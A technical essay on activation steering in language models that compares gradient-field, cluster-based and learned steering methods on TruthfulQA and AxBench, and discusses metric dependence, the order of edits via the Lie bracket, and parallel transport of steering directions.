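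*ODESteer* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores an activation by the logarithm of how much more common it is among desired examples than among undesired ones. If both groups are normally distributed, this score is linear when their spreads are equal and quadratic when they differ. In the quadratic case, the best direction changes from point to point, so the method takes several small steps and recalculates the direction at each one. It improved on earlier methods by 5.7% on TruthfulQA, 2.5% on a test of helpfulness and 2.4% on a test of toxicity.

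COBRAS, the method in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, builds a similar field on the sphere. At an activation x, it averages the logarithms Log(x, y) over nearby desired examples y and subtracts the corresponding average for undesired examples. These vectors all lie in the tangent space at x, so they can be added directly. Differences measured at other activations would have to be transported before they could be averaged. The table gives combined TruthfulQA scores (truthful times informative, in per cent) from the COBRAS experiments.

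| Model | Unsteered | Fixed vector | ODESteer | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 32.1 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 69.7 |

A fixed vector already gives most of the improvement over the unsteered model. COBRAS adds another 2 to 7 points, but some of that gain may not come from direction, because COBRAS also steers less when an activation already looks truthful.

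A gradient field needs labelled examples near every activation it steers. COBRAS therefore measures how well the examples cover a prompt and compares the result with a reference set. It weakens the steering for poorly covered prompts and switches it off for any prompt with less coverage than the whole reference set. On Llama, the researchers added a simpler gate of this kind to four steering methods, including the fixed vector. With the gate, accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics stayed close to the unsteered level, but TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points. Gating is sensible, but it leaves the method without a steering direction for activations far from the labelled examples.

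The gradient also depends on the metric. In the plane, the score s = x + y has gradient (1, 1). If we measure x in units ten times smaller, so that x′ = 10x, the score becomes x′/10 + y and its gradient is (0.1, 1). In the original units, that step is (0.01, 1), so the steering direction has turned from 45 degrees to about 89 degrees even though the score hasn't changed. The score determines which steps raise it, but finding the step that raises it most for its length requires a way to measure length. Dual steering addresses this problem for linear probes at the final layer by using a metric taken from the model's outputs.

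Some edits, such as moving every weekday to the next one, are not the gradient of any score. The weekdays form a loop, so a score whose gradient always pointed one day later would have to keep rising from Monday through Sunday and still return to its starting value on Monday, which is impossible. A score's gradient can still move activations towards a particular day, such as Thursday.

Steering can raise the score without producing the intended behaviour, because the gradient may follow directions that later layers barely use. Using a direction at every point removes path dependence and gives good local consistency where there are labels, but behavioural consistency still needs to be tested on the model's output.

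### Choosing a direction by cluster or context

IDEEA, the method of Wang and colleagues, chooses among steering vectors, one for each pair of clusters. It tries every way of pairing the clusters (720 for six on each side) and keeps the pairing whose vectors have the highest average cosine with one another. One version of the method uses the nearest cluster's vector, and another uses the vector with the smallest component perpendicular to the activation, to change the activation's direction as little as possible.

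On TruthfulQA, the least-disturbance version raised the combined score by an average of 34.2% over the unsteered models, and the nearest-cluster version by 28.5%. The best method that treats all inputs alike gained 17.4%. Llama 2 7B refused 37% of the questions when unsteered, 31% with a fixed vector, and 8% with the least-disturbance version. The least-disturbance version does better on average than the nearest-cluster version even though it doesn't choose the vector measured nearest to the input, so part of IDEEA's advantage may come from causing less damage rather than from matching the direction to the input's location in representation space.

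Giving the method more local freedom lowered its score. When each activation combined its nearest cluster on each side, without a fixed pairing, the score fell by an average of 0.033 compared with the nearest-cluster version. Letting the number of clusters differ between the two sides lowered it by another 0.041. Directions chosen independently in each place are noisy, and making them consistent improved the score.

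IDEEA removes path dependence, but its field jumps at cluster boundaries, so two almost identical activations on either side of a boundary can get quite different vectors. It also intervenes at many layers, and Wang and colleagues point out that steering an early layer shifts the activations at later layers away from those used to form the clusters.

A trained network can produce a smoother field. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a network that takes an activation and a concept and returns a velocity, which they follow for several steps. They tested it on AxBench, which combines 0-to-2 ratings of how well an answer expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. On concepts left out of training, it scored 1.015 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 1.113 with a 9-billion-parameter one, ahead of asking for the concept in the prompt.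 The learned paths were curved and varied from token to token.

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) attaches small trainable matrices to the model's attention layers instead of adding a vector, and trains them on pairs of better and worse answers pooled over many concepts. The matrices stay fixed after training, but their effect on an activation depends on the surrounding text, because attention does. On AxBench, MetaSteer scored between 1.51 and 1.62 across six models, against 0.97 to 1.53 for prompting, again on concepts absent from training. These scores aren't comparable with those of Jin and colleagues. Prompting alone scored 1.05 on the smaller Gemma model in the MetaSteer tests, more than the score of 1.015 that beat prompting in their paper.

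Jafari and colleagues also compared MetaSteer's average shift with an ordinary steering vector for 150 concepts. The two agreed best for broad changes, such as switching language or output format, and worst for changes such as how to frame an argument. They note that a low cosine doesn't rule out some other fixed direction. MetaSteer is also hard to interpret as a direction field because the same matrices serve every concept, so the model has to determine from its input which concept is wanted. Its success could come largely from better instruction-following, which would not be evidence about the geometry of activations.

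### The order of edits

Even a perfect direction field for each concept leaves a problem when someone applies two edits in a row, which is easy to mistake for path dependence. Take two fields on the plane,

X = (1, 0) and Y = (0, x).

X moves every point to the right at speed 1. Y moves a point upwards at a speed equal to its x-coordinate. Starting at the origin, following X for a time s leads to (s, 0), and following Y for a time t then leads to (s, st). In the other order, Y leaves the point at the origin because x is 0, and X then moves it to (s, 0). The two results differ by (0, st).

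The Lie bracket from the torsion formula measures this gap. If DX and DY are the matrices of first derivatives of the two fields, then

[X, Y] = DY·X − DX·Y.

Here DX is zero, and DY·X, the rate at which Y changes as one moves along X, is (0, 1). For small s and t, the endpoint of "X then Y" minus the endpoint of "Y then X" is approximately st[X, Y], and in this example it is exactly that. *Control Laws in Aging and Longevity* (2026) applies the bracket to the question of whether the order of two anti-ageing treatments matters. Following X, Y, −X and −Y in turn, each for a short time ε, leaves the system displaced from its start by about ε²[X, Y].

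The plane is flat, so parallel transport on it is independent of the path, yet the order of these edits matters. The opposite can happen as well. On a globe, changing the longitude by 10 degrees and the latitude by 10 degrees leads to the same place in either order, although the globe is curved and transport around the resulting loop turns a vector. The general formula for curvature keeps the two effects apart:

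R(X, Y)V = ∇_X ∇_Y V − ∇_Y ∇_X V − ∇_[X,Y] V.

The last term subtracts the change in V that arises only because X and Y fail to close the loop.

Gradient fields can have the same problem. The scores x and xy have the gradients (1, 0) and (y, x), whose bracket is again (0, 1). Suppose x measured formality and xy measured dry humour, which is easier to add to formal text. The humour edit would then have more effect if the text were made formal first. Order doesn't matter when both vectors are computed at the same activation and added in a single step, or when fixed vectors are added at one layer. It can matter again when the edits happen at different layers, because the earlier layer's edit always comes first. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), which presents a toolkit for combining steering methods, says that researchers don't yet understand the effect of their order well.

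Fitted coordinates, such as the grid coordinates of Wurgaft and colleagues, remove both path dependence and the order problem. Moving two squares right and one up leads to the same square as moving one up and two right, as long as both moves stay on the fitted surface. The concept must again have enough structure to supply the coordinates.

### Few labels and directions from different places

Transport could still be useful where labels are scarce, for example if a researcher has hundreds of labelled pairs in one region of activation space and ten in another. Braun's differences for individual pairs were between about two and more than four times as long as their mean, depending on the behaviour. If the scatter is random noise, a local estimate that averages ten differences is typically 29 degrees away from the true direction when this ratio is 2, and 51 degrees away when it is 4. With 150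 pairs, these errors fall to 8 and 18 degrees.

A transported vector is useful if its error is smaller than that. The error includes any real change in the best direction that the transport rule doesn't capture, so nobody can know it in advance. Without labels at the destination, the only way to check it is to steer and look at the output. A few labels might be best used to choose between candidates, such as the untransported vector and the results of two or three transport rules.

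Transport also gives a way to compare directions found in different places. IDEEA makes such comparisons when it pairs clusters, using the ordinary cosine. This amounts to comparing vectors by translation, which can favour a wrong pairing on a curved set. Suppose the activations without a behaviour form a ring of radius 1, those with it form a ring of radius 1.5, and each ring has four clusters, at east, north, west and south. The correct pairing gives vectors that all point outwards. Their average cosine is −0.33, because vectors from opposite clusters have a cosine of −1 and the other pairs have a cosine of 0. A pairing that sends the eastern cluster to the north and the northern one to the east, and keeps the other two correct, has an average of −0.25, so the rule ranks it above the correct pairing.

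Carrying the four outward vectors around the ring with the projection rule for perpendicular directions would make them agree. Deciding whether two regions have "the same" steering direction requires a rule of this kind, even for someone who never steers with a transported vector. So does averaging noisy directions from several regions, which is what anatomists use transport for.

A field learned from pooled data can combine labels from many regions and give a direction where labels are sparse, without using a connection. But it still has to extend what it learned to places without labels, and it does so by some rule, even if nobody chose that rule. A linear score extends its direction by translation. For a more flexible network, the rule depends on the network's design and training. That rule may be better or worse than transport, and it is much harder to inspect.

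On the other hand, pooled training can learn from behaviour, which the Levi-Civita connection doesn't use. If the steering directions for many concepts change in similar ways between two regions, a network could learn that pattern and apply it to a new concept. The results of Jin and colleagues and of Jafari and colleagues on unseen concepts make this plausible but don't test it directly, because a new concept isn't the same as a new region. Researchers could test it by withholding one concept's labels in one region while keeping those of other concepts there, then comparing the pooled field with a transported vector and an unchanged one. I expect the pooled field to steer better when many related concepts have labels in that region, and transport to have its best chance when none do.
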